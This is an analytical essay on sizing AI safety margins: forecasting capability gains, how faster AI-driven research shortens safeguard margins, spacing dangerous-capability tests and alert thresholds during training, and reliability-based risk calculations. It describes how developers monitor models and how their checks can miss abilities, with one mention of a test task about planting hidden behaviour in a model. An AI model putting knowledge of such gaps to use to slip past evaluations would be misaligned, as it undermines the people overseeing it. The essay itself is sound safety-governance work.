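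The researchers forecast that in early 2026 agents would solve about 55% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with simple agent software and little elicitation, and about 85% with the best elicitation. (Their detailed results give 54% and 87% for January.) In its summary of the work, Apollo Research (2025) forecast that the best agents would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

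The forecast for the best agents was close. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a few points below the January forecast. In April 2026 it reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview, which its staff had been using since February, so a model above 90% existed at almost exactly the forecast time.

The forecast for simple agents was much too low. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, Opus 4.5 solved about 74% of the problems with a minimal agent that had little more than a command line. Apollo Research expected simple agents to reach 90% in January 2028. In the forecasting method, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by a constant percentage each month, which puts 74% in late 2026, about a year after Opus 4.5 reached it. The comparison is imperfect because the two agents were different, but the 20-point gap between the forecast and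 the result is about twice the method's typical error in the earlier test.

The most likely explanation is that the forecasters fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before developers began training models to reason at length and to work as agents. Some of the forecasters thought their forecasts too conservative for that reason. Developers have since built into the models much of what elaborate agent software used to supply. The forecasts had put the best agents about 30 points ahead of simple ones, but with Opus 4.5 the difference was about 7 points. A developer today may therefore need to allow less for gains from other people's agent software and more for gains from its own post-training of the next model.

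The same curve gives a rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain from 2025 agent software. The increase from 33% to 62.2% raised the odds of success from 0.5 to 1.6, and simple agents would have needed about 14 months of ordinary progress to improve that much. If a year of progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective compute, 14 months is equivalent to about a 13-fold increase. This is within the range that Davidson and colleagues found in 2023, but the estimate relies on a single model and an assumed rate of progress.

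### How faster progress shortens a margin

The ninefold figure comes from an illustration in Anthropic's 2026 policy. Anthropic supposes that in an ordinary year a developer uses 3 times as much compute and its methods become 3 times as efficient, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute. It defines double the rate of progress as two years' worth of progress in one year. Effective compute then grows by 9 × 9 = 81 times, and not by 18 times, as someone might expect from doubling 9. (Doubling researchers' productivity is a different matter, because it need not double the rate of progress.)

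Suppose a developer's safeguard holds up to 9 times the effective compute of its current model. At the ordinary rate, its newest model will reach that limit in twelve months. At double speed it will take six. For any margin, written as a safety factor M, and any speed v, where 1 is the ordinary rate:

months until the margin runs out = 12 × log M / (v × log 9)

The time a given margin lasts is inversely proportional to the speed of progress, but the margin needed to cover a fixed period grows exponentially with that speed. Covering a full year requires a factor of 9 at the ordinary rate, 81 at double speed and 729 at triple speed. If progress doubled in speed, a developer that needs a year to build its next safeguard would have to multiply its margin by 9 rather than 2.

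These calculations assume a constant rate of progress. If progress starts at the ordinary rate and rises steadily to double that rate over a year, the ninefold margin lasts a little under nine months. A developer that measured the rate at the start and assumed it would stay the same would overestimate how long the margin lasts by about three months.

### The evidence on speed

The most direct outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between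 March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

This estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

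Outsiders cannot settle which figure is best. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's public and private estimates also differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the August risk report's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research with the private version, which called it plausible that the overall figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters under a policy with a threshold at 2. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met that threshold on the basis of what it expected from future models. The same difference changes how long a ninefold safety margin lasts by only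 about three days.

The cause of the acceleration affects how long it is likely to continue. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If better models help researchers build the next ones faster, the speed of progress could keep rising. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study. The weaker claim about bottlenecks is enough for setting a margin, since a developer has no good reason to assume that progress will return to its normal speed while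 its safeguard is in use.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. In Anthropic's illustration, compute and better methods each contribute a factor of 3 a year. If total progress rose to a factor of 81 a year while compute still tripled, better methods would have to supply the other factor of 27. Compute would then account for a quarter of the progress on a logarithmic scale, down from half. A developer that tries to stay within its margin by limiting the compute for its next run would have much less control over the result.

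METR acknowledged that progress during its baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster than it is. But *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that progress on several measures of capability sped up at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so the baseline period may already have been fast by older standards. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose results are hard to verify, and METR's estimate has the same limitation. A developer worried about an ability that is hard to test, such as practical laboratory skill, therefore cannot tell from this evidence whether it is improving at twice the old rate.

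The speed of progress is also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's models score near the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks, which can make progress look slower than it is. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in METR's tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research.

In October 2026, by contrast, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. By late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's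 leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

The two companies use different indices, so their results do not contradict each other. Argon shows that a single model can exceed its forecast even when the average pace is steady. A forecast based only on release dates would have missed the increase, but if the company's explanation is right, one that also used the planned compute would have predicted at least part of it.

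Under the assumption that a given rise in the index always corresponds to the same multiple of effective compute, METR's figures translate into margins as follows:

| Speed of progress | Life of a ninefold margin | Margin needed for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary rate) | 12 months | 3 |
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 9.2 months | 4.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 8.6 months | 4.7 |
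| 2 (METR's main estimate) | 6 months | 9 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 4 months | 27 |

The ordinary rate of 9 times a year is Anthropic's illustration, not a measurement, so a developer should replace it with its own figure. It should also plan for a speed towards the upper end of its range, for the same reason that it uses a high estimate of the next model's score. At triple speed, six months of protection requires a 27-fold margin, and few developers will have a safeguard that far ahead of their models. A developer can instead make the margin cover a shorter period. Two months at triple speed requires only a 3-fold margin, provided the developer can test its models and strengthen its safeguards every two months.

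## Space the tests and set alert thresholds during training

A developer with a short margin has to notice when a model is about to use it up. Thorough tests take days or weeks, so developers can't run them continuously, and the model keeps improving between them. Developers therefore set an alert threshold, a test result that a model should reach well before it reaches the capability threshold. If the gap between the two thresholds, called the buffer, is large enough, a model that just misses the alert threshold at one test will trigger the alert at the next while still below the capability threshold.

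### Anthropic's 2023 scheme

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so the alert would go off at a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would reach the capability threshold. The buffer was larger than the test interval so that training could continue during the tests. Anthropic has since replaced this scheme, most thoroughly in the February 2026 version of the policy covered by GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but the numbers still make a good worked example.

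Let T be the effective compute at which the model would reach the capability threshold. The alert is then at T/6. In the worst case, a test takes place just before the model reaches T/6 and doesn't trigger the alert. The next test comes at four times that compute, or 2T/3. This test triggers the alert, and effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model reaches the threshold.

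How long that factor lasts depends on the run. If the chips work at a constant rate, each day adds the same amount of compute, so getting from two thirds of T to T takes half as long again as the run has already lasted. For a model that would reach T on day 90, the worst case looks like this:

| Day | Effective compute | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Just under T/6 | Test, no alert |
| 60 | 2T/3 | Next test, alert |
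| 90 | T | Model reaches the capability threshold |

The model is above the alert level for 45 days before anyone knows, and the developer then has 30 days to finish the test and act on the result.

A more ambitious run leaves much less time. Suppose the developer plans to reach 10T on day 90. The model then reaches T on day 9, and in the worst case the alert goes off on day 6. The factor is still 1.5, but it now leaves three days, which is probably too few to finish the test.

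### A rule for spacing tests

Growth between tests is only one of the things that use up a buffer. The model also grows during a test if training continues. And the developer may have put the alert in the wrong place, so that it goes off at a higher level of effective compute than intended. In the worst case all three happen together. A test takes place just below the real alert level, the model grows by the full interval before the next test, and it grows a little more before the results arrive. To keep the model below T, the developer needs:

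buffer ≥ interval × growth during testing × error in placing the alert

With an interval of 4 and a buffer of 6, the product of the last two factors must not exceed 1.5. In the 90-day example, the model grows by a factor of 70/60, or 1.17, during a ten-day test that starts on day 60. That leaves a factor of about 1.3 for error in placing the alert.

An error of a factor of 2 makes the scheme fail, because tests are a factor of 4 apart in compute and 4 × 2 = 8, which exceeds the alert's margin of 6. The alert the developer meant to set at T/6 is really at T/3, which the model reaches on day 30. A test just before then doesn't trigger the alert, and the next is due on day 120, a month after the model has passed the threshold. An error of this size isn't unusual, since missing a forecast score by a few points can be equivalent to more than a factor of 2 in compute.

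The worst case will not happen every time. If the tests fall at random relative to the alert (on a logarithmic scale), then with an error of 2, the model is already past T in about 21% of cases when the alerting test begins. If it also grows by 17% during testing, that share rises to 32% by the time the results arrive. Both rates are high for a scheme meant to prevent overshoot.

The developer can enlarge the buffer, test more often or pause training during tests:

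| Interval | Growth during testing | Error in placing the alert | Buffer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 1 (none) | 4.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 1 (training paused) | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3 | 7.2 |

A larger buffer makes the developer respond earlier. At Anthropic's illustrative rate of ninefold growth a year, a buffer of 6 equals about 10 months of progress and a buffer of 9.6 equals about 12 months. Testing at every doubling instead of every fourfold increase requires twice as many tests but halves the buffer needed. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that it might test at every doubling once its models became more dangerous. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, allows for more frequent tests or a different alert threshold if fast progress makes its buffer inadequate.

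More frequent tests also help when a test misses an ability the model has. With fourfold spacing, one miss lets the model reach up to 16 times the alert level before the next test, which is beyond a buffer of 6. With a test at every doubling, one miss lets it reach up to 4 times the alert level, the same as the worst case for fourfold spacing with no misses.

The developer should measure each interval from the last model it tested fully. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies whose models are still behind the frontier, does this. If the developer compared each model with its immediate predecessor, two successive threefold increases would produce a ninefold increase without a test.

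Developers also have to measure the interval between tests in effective compute, not just computation or training text. SII and Xinxu AI's *No Second Run* (2026) describes the training of 801-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters. After 1 trillion tokens, the model averaged 56.8 on 22 benchmarks. A pilot with an earlier recipe had needed 3 trillion tokens to reach 56.5. On this measure, the better recipe and data increased effective compute about threefold, which a developer counting tokens would have missed. Some of that gain may reflect training data closer to the benchmarks rather than greater general ability.

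METR's template also requires a full evaluation at least every six months, to catch gains from better tools and fine-tuning. The spacing rule applies to these tests too. At twice the ordinary rate of progress, a model line can improve by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in six months. Part of that would come from pretraining, which would trigger a test sooner. But if most of it came after pretraining, a buffer of 6 might not cover the gap between tests.

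### Where to put the alert

Developers can rarely test for a dangerous capability directly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a bioweapon. Testers can't let an amateur try to build one with a model's help, but they can ask the model questions about how to make a pathogen. Such proxy tests are easier than the real task, which makes them suitable for an alert. METR's template recommends tasks that seem to be prerequisites for the dangerous capability, so that a model that can't do them very likely lacks it.

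Under the template, the developer should publish two scores for each benchmark. The first is an early warning threshold, below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the capability. The second is the developer's best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. The difference between them is a buffer in points, which the developer has to convert into effective compute.

That conversion is easy to get wrong. METR's template lists a human expert score of 79% on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures. Suppose a developer takes 79% as the dangerous level and sets its alert at 70%. Under the Apple researchers' scaling law, ignoring the correction for guessing, going from 70% to 79% takes 7.9 times as much compute if the exponent is 0.20, but only 5.2 times as much if it is 0.25. Uncertainty about the exponent alone can therefore misplace the alert by a factor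 of 1.5 in compute, which equals all the slack in Anthropic's scheme.

A developer can check its conversion on a harmless ability that its models already have. It compares the effective compute at which its models first passed the easier test with the effective compute at which they first showed the full ability. If the second is 3 times the first and the developer expected 6 times, its alert thresholds may be off by a factor of 2. The dangerous ability might behave differently, but several such checks would show how large the errors tend to be.

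Anthropic's 2023 alert for autonomous capabilities shows how much chance can affect a test. The company listed five example tasks, such as planting a hidden behaviour in an open model, each meant to take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because Anthropic expected that developers could easily improve on a 10% success rate. The alert went off if the model passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic chose the 50% threshold to create the buffer but gave no calculation linking it to a factor of 6.

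If the five tasks are equally hard and all attempts are independent, the chance of an alert depends on the model's success rate as follows:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of an alert |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 20% | 99% |

A model with the 10% success rate that concerned Anthropic would fail to trigger the alert nearly a quarter of the time. Using twenty tasks instead of five raises the chance of an alert at that rate to 95% and lowers it to about 25% for a model with a 5% success rate. Adding tasks therefore reduces both misses and false alarms, but lowering the pass mark reduces misses and increases false alarms. Anthropic called its five tasks placeholders and expected to add variety.

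False alarms matter because they interrupt training. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause training after an alert unless it already had the next level's protections in place. If it then concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could write new tests, update the policy and continue. Developers need some way to correct a bad test, but this one let Anthropic reconsider the test when a stopped run gave it the strongest reason to want a different result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that experts should agree on thresholds while they design a test, because disputes are far more damaging once the results are in. A developer could also decide beforehand what evidence would justify replacing a test and who outside the training team must approve it.

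Testing in two stages reduces interruptions. In some areas, Anthropic planned to run a simple multiple-choice test first and a thorough test only if the model did well. Suppose the first test misses 2% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones, while the second misses 5% and wrongly flags 10%. If their errors are independent, the pair wrongly flags only 3% of safe models but misses about 7% of dangerous ones. The second test can't catch a dangerous model that the first has cleared, so the developer should set the first test's alert threshold very low and accept many false alarms from it.

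### Testing an unfinished model

Even a well-placed alert may fail to trigger during training, because an unfinished model's raw scores can hide improvement. *No Second Run* reports that the average benchmark score of 801-30B stayed near 61 between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens. When the team gave each saved copy the same light fine-tuning on mathematics, science, code and following instructions, the average rose from 65.3 to 66.8 over the same interval. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the raw average was again nearly flat, but the average after fine-tuning rose from 70.5 to 72.9.

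Raw scores also rank the copies differently from scores after fine-tuning. The correlation between a copy's rank before and after fine-tuning was 0.80 across thirteen copies from the earlier part of the run, but only 0.44 across ten copies from the later part. Even in the earlier group, the copy that scored best after fine-tuning had ranked sixth before it.

These differences are small, and the team used different benchmarks before and after fine-tuning and fine-tuned with only one random seed. But the remedy takes so little compute that it is worth using even if the problem is modest. One pass through the fine-tuning data used less than a thousandth as many tokens as pretraining. A developer could likewise fine-tune on training data for its proxy tests.

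The team found that for most models, scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of fine-tuning data. This lets a developer estimate the score a model would reach with more data. If an unfinished model scores 40% after a small amount of fine-tuning and gains 6 points for each tenfold increase in data, 100 times as much data would bring it to about 52%. The developer should compare the alert threshold with 52% rather than 40%. This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which may add much more.

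Scores also depend on the prompt and answer format. The same copy of 801-30B scored differently on the same benchmark under different test procedures, and the best procedure changed during the run, so the team took the highest score at each point. A developer that settles on one format at the start of a run may later mistake the effect of a poor format for a lack of ability.

An older post-trained model can indicate which failures post-training is likely to fix. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared the gains that separate reinforcement learning runs produced on individual problems. Between models from different families, the median correlation was 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for another. An existing post-trained model predicted a new run's gains better than any signal from the base model alone. Each comparison used runs that began from the same base model, so a developer still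 pretraining a model would have to post-train an early copy and assume that the gains carry over to later copies. Correlations of this size could help the developer choose which failed tasks to examine, but they could not rule out an ability.

Post-training needs its own schedule of tests. The effective compute that Anthropic inferred from a model's loss hardly changes during reinforcement learning, so a rule that requires a test after each fourfold increase would never trigger one, however much the model learned. The developer can instead space the tests by the compute used in reinforcement learning, or by points gained on a quick benchmark that it runs every day.

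### Forecasting the rest of the run

Tests measure what the model can do now, but developers also want to predict during the run what it will be able to do at the end. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) make this prediction from the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word as it reads an expert's solution (in practice, usually one written by a stronger model). The model doesn't have to solve anything itself. The probability it gives to the right next step may rise even while it still can't solve the problem.

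They turned these probabilities into 80 proxy metrics. One measures how often the expert's next word is among the model's five most likely choices, giving some words more weight than others. For each benchmark, they fitted curves to the first half of the available training record and chose the metric whose curve best predicted the second half. They then used that metric to forecast the model's benchmark score.

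Patel and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used only the first 80,000 training steps to forecast its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into the run. Their forecasts were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 5.9 points for forecasts based on loss and 5.5 for those based on compute.

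If the method worked as well for a dangerous capability, it could give a warning on day 5 of a 90-day run. The average includes some large errors, though. The proxy metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On a set of elementary science questions, their forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast based on compute was almost exactly right. All ten results also come from one training run of one model.

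There is less evidence for hard tasks. On six difficult reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues predicted the proxy metrics about 4 times ahead in pretraining, but did not forecast the benchmark scores. During post-training, they predicted the metrics less than 2 times ahead. They did not test the method on agents. An accurate forecast of a metric is useful for an alert only if the developer knows what value of the metric corresponds to the dangerous ability.

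Any such method should at least beat the simplest forecast, which is that the latest result will not change. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) had language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, forecast runs in progress. The models beat the simple forecast on some sources of runs and did worse on others, and none beat it overall. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol how a run was configured increased its error by 21%. However, a developer should not use the simple forecast to set a margin, because it assumes that the model will stop improving.

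Proxy metrics need only one pass through each solution, so a developer can calculate them for every saved copy of the model. The developer could run the next full test early if the forecast is worrying, without ever postponing a test because the forecast is reassuring. An inaccurate forecast would then lead to extra tests without weakening the spacing rule.

### A warning sign inside the model

Researchers can also look for a change inside the network that precedes an ability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Levi Howe did this for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. Induction depends on a simpler part that forms first, an attention head that attends to the previous token. Howe set an alarm to go off when this head reached a certain strength.

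The main experiment used 30 tiny two-layer models, identical except for their random seeds, trained on an artificial language. All learned induction suddenly, after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of training. Training loss ranked the models by timing just as well, but its median warning was only 50 steps.

Howe used 15 of the models to work out a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the correct time for all 15 of the others. Howe then tried it on new models without changing the rule. The interval contained the correct time for 10 out of 10 models with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and for 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language.

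The rule failed in a later experiment, where halving either the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of text in each training step) made the warning period about 2.3 times as long. The ratio between the time of the alarm and the time the ability appeared stayed fairly constant, at about 84% across 80 runs, so multiplying the alarm time by 1.19 gives a better forecast of when the ability will appear. An interval based on this ratio was right for all 5 models tested at a new learning rate.

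The alarm can also go off when the ability will not develop. Howe trained models that could not learn induction because their text contained no repetition or they had only one layer. In the original language, the alarm did not go off. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. The simple alarm went off in all ten runs where induction could not develop.

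Requiring both the previous-token head and an early sign of the behaviour removed all ten false alarms and gave a longer warning. Across all the experiments, the appropriate signal produced no false alarms in 33 runs without the ability, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence.

Even a perfect alarm of this kind would leave little room. If it goes off 84% of the way through the time it takes to reach the threshold, the remaining margin is a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.5 in the worst case of Anthropic's scheme. In a run that reaches the threshold on day 90, the warning would come on day 76. An internal alarm could still be a valuable backup, because a badly placed test score would not affect it.

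Induction is also a favourable case because researchers already knew its precursor, whereas they don't know the precursors of most dangerous abilities. Howe found that the previous-token head formed before induction in three families of public models, but the records for those models contain too few runs per configuration to test forecasts for individual seeds.

A frontier developer also has only one full-size run, so it can't measure false alarms by training dozens of large models that lack the ability. It could train small ones, but would then have to assume that the signal works the same way at full size. It would also have to recalibrate the alarm whenever it changed its training method in a way that affected the timing. Such changes may be frequent. The 801-30B team went through more than 130 versions of its infrastructure code.

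### What to log

A reviewer should be able to recalculate the spacing rule from what actually happened. For that, the developer needs to keep:

- The capability threshold, the alert threshold, the buffer and the assumed value of each factor in the rule, all recorded before the run starts. Howe published each forecasting rule in a public, time-stamped record before collecting the data to test it.
- The effective compute at the start of each test and when the results arrived. These figures give the real interval and the real growth during testing.
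- The fine-tuning, tools, number of attempts and budget behind each score. In 2023 Anthropic set a limit of roughly $1,000 per attempt at a task and wanted a person to read the records of failures, since a fault in the test software can look like a missing ability.
- Every change to the training method, the tests or the alert threshold, with the reason and the person who approved it.
- Every forecast made during the run, next to the later result, including false alarms.
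- Saved copies of the model from each test.

Reviewers can use the saved copies to check the error in placing the alert, which is the hardest factor to estimate. If testers later find a better way to bring out an ability, they can apply it to the old copies and see when the alert should have gone off. Suppose it went off at 60 units of effective compute, but the new method triggers it in a copy from 30 units. The alert was then late by at least a factor of 2, and the developer should allow for that in its next run.

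Under METR's template, an outside organisation approves the case for each increase in scale before training continues, and audits the developer's compliance every year. It can't do either job well if it sees only the final scores. The developer also has to guard the copies of the model saved during training against theft as carefully as the finished model.

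## Calculate the margin: a worked example

In the first example, a developer planned a run at 10 times the effective compute of its current model and trusted its safeguard up to 30 times. Three modest errors used up that margin. A developer that can estimate the typical size of such errors can calculate how likely they are to use up the margin, and how much smaller the run must be to make that unlikely. The numbers below are invented, so only the method applies to a real run.

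### Three estimates and their errors

Errors in effective compute multiply, so the developer works with base-10 logarithms. Each quantity has a best estimate and a spread, the standard deviation of its logarithm. With a spread of 0.20, the true value is within a factor of 1.6 of the estimate about two thirds of the time, and within a factor of 2.5 about 95% of the time.

| Quantity | Best estimate | Spread | 95% range |
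|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard limit | 30 times | 0.20 | 12 to 74 |
| Planned run | 10 times | 0.20 | 4 to 25 |
| Later gains | 2 times | 0.15 | 1 to 4 |

The developer knows how much computation it will buy, but not how capable the resulting model will be. The spread of 0.20 for the planned run covers that forecasting error, and past forecasts suggest that this value is not especially pessimistic.

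Later gains double the expected capability from 10 to 20. The nominal safety factor is therefore 30 / 20 = 1.5, which is 0.176 as a logarithm. If the three errors are independent, the combined spread is:

√(0.20² + 0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.32

Dividing 0.176 by 0.32 gives a reliability index of 0.55. If the errors are also normally distributed, the model has about a 29% chance of exceeding the safeguard limit. Aircraft fly safely with the same factor of 1.5 because engineers know loads and strengths far more precisely.

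### How small must the run be?

For a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, the index must be 2.33. The gap must then be 2.33 × 0.32 = 0.745, a safety factor of 10^0.745, or about 5.6. With a limit of 30 and a factor of 2 for later gains, the largest run the developer can allow is 30 / (2 × 5.6), or about 2.7 times the current model.

| Accepted chance | Safety factor | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1.5 | 10 times |
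| 10% | 2.6 | 5.8 times |
| 5% | 3.4 | 4.5 times |
| 1% | 5.6 | 2.7 times |
| 0.1% | 9.8 | 1.5 times |

To keep the run at 10 times and the chance at 1%, the developer would need a safeguard that holds up to 111 times.

The margins are this large because the uncertainty is large. JCSS lowers its reliability targets once the standard deviation of the load or strength passes 40% of its average. A spread of 0.20 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 49% of the average, so the forecast and the safeguard limit both exceed that threshold.

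### A 5% chance of a jump

So far, the example has covered only ordinary errors. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the new model gains an ability that makes it as dangerous as a model with ten times its effective compute. The ability could appear suddenly, or it could come from a better training recipe, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, could raise the scores that models reach with the same compute.

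With a factor of 5.6, a model that jumps has a 79% chance of exceeding the limit, and a model that doesn't has a 1% chance. The overall chance is:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 79% = 4.9%

To get back to 1%, the developer needs a factor of about 19. That limits the run to 0.8 times the current model, which rules out training a larger one. The next table shows how the result depends on the chance of a jump.

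| Chance of a tenfold jump | Factor for a 1% risk | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 2.7 times |
| 0.5% | 6.3 | 2.4 times |
| 1% | 7.3 | 2.0 times |
| 2% | 10.6 | 1.4 times |
| 5% | 18.6 | 0.8 times |

A slightly wider margin is enough if the chance of a jump is well below the accepted risk, but the margin has to cover most of the jump if the chance is well above it. The developer therefore needs to know whether that chance is above or below 1%, though a more exact figure would be hard to defend.

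The last row is probably too strict. It uses the same chance of a jump for small and large runs, but a model no bigger than the current one is less likely to gain a new ability. If 5% is right for a tenfold run, the largest acceptable run is probably between 0.8 and 2.7 times.

### What better measurement is worth

This calculation leaves out the jump. If the developer tests the model partway through training, on a schedule that follows the spacing rule, the test halves the spread of the forecast from 0.20 to 0.10. The required factor falls only from 5.6 to 4.2.

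| Improvement | Factor for a 1% risk | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 2.7 times |
| Halve the forecast's spread | 4.2 | 3.5 times |
| Forecast perfectly | 3.8 | 3.9 times |
| Halve the spread of the safeguard limit | 4.2 | 3.5 times |
| Halve both spreads | 3.0 | 5.0 times |

Even with a perfect forecast, the developer would need a safety margin of a factor of 3.8, because it still wouldn't know exactly where its safeguard fails. After the test, uncertainty about the safeguard limit accounts for 55% of the remaining variance.

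Its real share may be larger, because the limit is an extrapolation and a spread of 0.20 may be optimistic. With a spread of 0.40, the 95% range for the limit would run from 5 to 182 times. The test would then reduce the factor only from 12.5 to 10.5.

An error in the estimated limit also changes the risk. If the safeguard works only up to 20 times, not 30, a run sized for a 1% risk of exceeding the limit has a 3.8% chance of doing so.

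This developer's first priority is to test for jumps. If the test catches nine jumps in ten, and the developer stops the run when the test finds one, finding none would cut the chance of a jump from 5% to about 0.5%. Together with the narrower forecast, that would reduce the factor from 19 to 4.8. The second priority is to measure the safeguard limit more precisely or raise it. Raising it from 30 to 39 times would allow as large a run as halving the forecast's spread would.

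A developer that starts a run of 3.5 times because it expects a better forecast later has to be willing to stop if the test shows that the model is stronger than expected.

### Choosing the accepted probability

The 1% was a placeholder. In *Target Reliability II*, a lecture on structural design, Köhler (2025) chooses such figures by minimising the cost of safety plus the expected cost of failure, the same kind of calculation Vrouwenvelder uses.

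For an AI developer, the main cost of a margin is delay. Suppose each month of delay costs $100 million and effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. If the model outgrows its safeguard, there is a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion. Without the jump, the costs are:

| Accepted chance | Delay in months | Cost of delay | Expected harm | Total |
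|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0 | $0 | $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 10% | 2.9 | $0.3 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 5% | 4.4 | $0.4 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 1% | 7.2 | $0.7 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 0.1% | 10.2 | $1.0 billion | $0.01 billion | $1.0 billion |

The total is lowest when the accepted chance of disaster is about 1.6%. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the best chance to accept would be about 0.12%, which would add another 3.6 months of delay.

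The result also depends on whose losses count. The company pays for the delay, but other people would suffer most of the harm. If the company counted only a tenth of the harm, any margin would cost it more than it saved, and it would go ahead with the tenfold run. This is a good reason not to let the company choose alone. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which had 166 expert participants, respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

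Köhler argues that what a society will spend to save lives should not depend on how profitable a project is, so engineers calculate a second limit from the expected deaths and the amount society will pay to prevent each one. The design has to meet both limits. Suppose the disaster would kill a million people, and society would pay $5 million to prevent each death. A 1 in 100 chance of the disaster means 10,000 expected deaths, which society would pay $50 billion to prevent. The accepted chance then falls to 0.26%, however much money the model would make.

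Harm also depends on how many people and systems the model can reach. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) multiplies effective compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one of which is the model's reach. A fully isolated model would score almost zero, so the proposal sets a minimum reach factor for very capable models. A developer could similarly accept a higher chance for a model that only a few staff can use, but only slightly higher, because reach can grow quickly.

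### Comparing the figure with other people's limits

The developer can check its answer against the risks that other industries accept. In the example, a 1% chance that the model outgrows the safeguard, multiplied by a 1% chance of disaster if it does, gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. *Responsible Scaling*, a critique of Anthropic's policy by the think tank IAPS, found maximum tolerances between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion a year for events that kill at least 1,000 people. If the example covers one year, its risk is at the most permissive end of that range. A limit of 1 in a million would require a factor of 15.5 and rule out any model larger than the current one.

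Some regulators are stricter about large accidents than a simple cost calculation would require. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. The cost calculation would require it to be only about ten times less likely.

Cost calculations give almost no guidance for harms as large as human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates the largest risk of immediate extinction worth taking in exchange for 30% annual economic growth. With future benefits discounted at 3% a year, the same model gives 45%, 0.28% or 0.001%, depending on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The highest figure is nearly 40,000 times the lowest.

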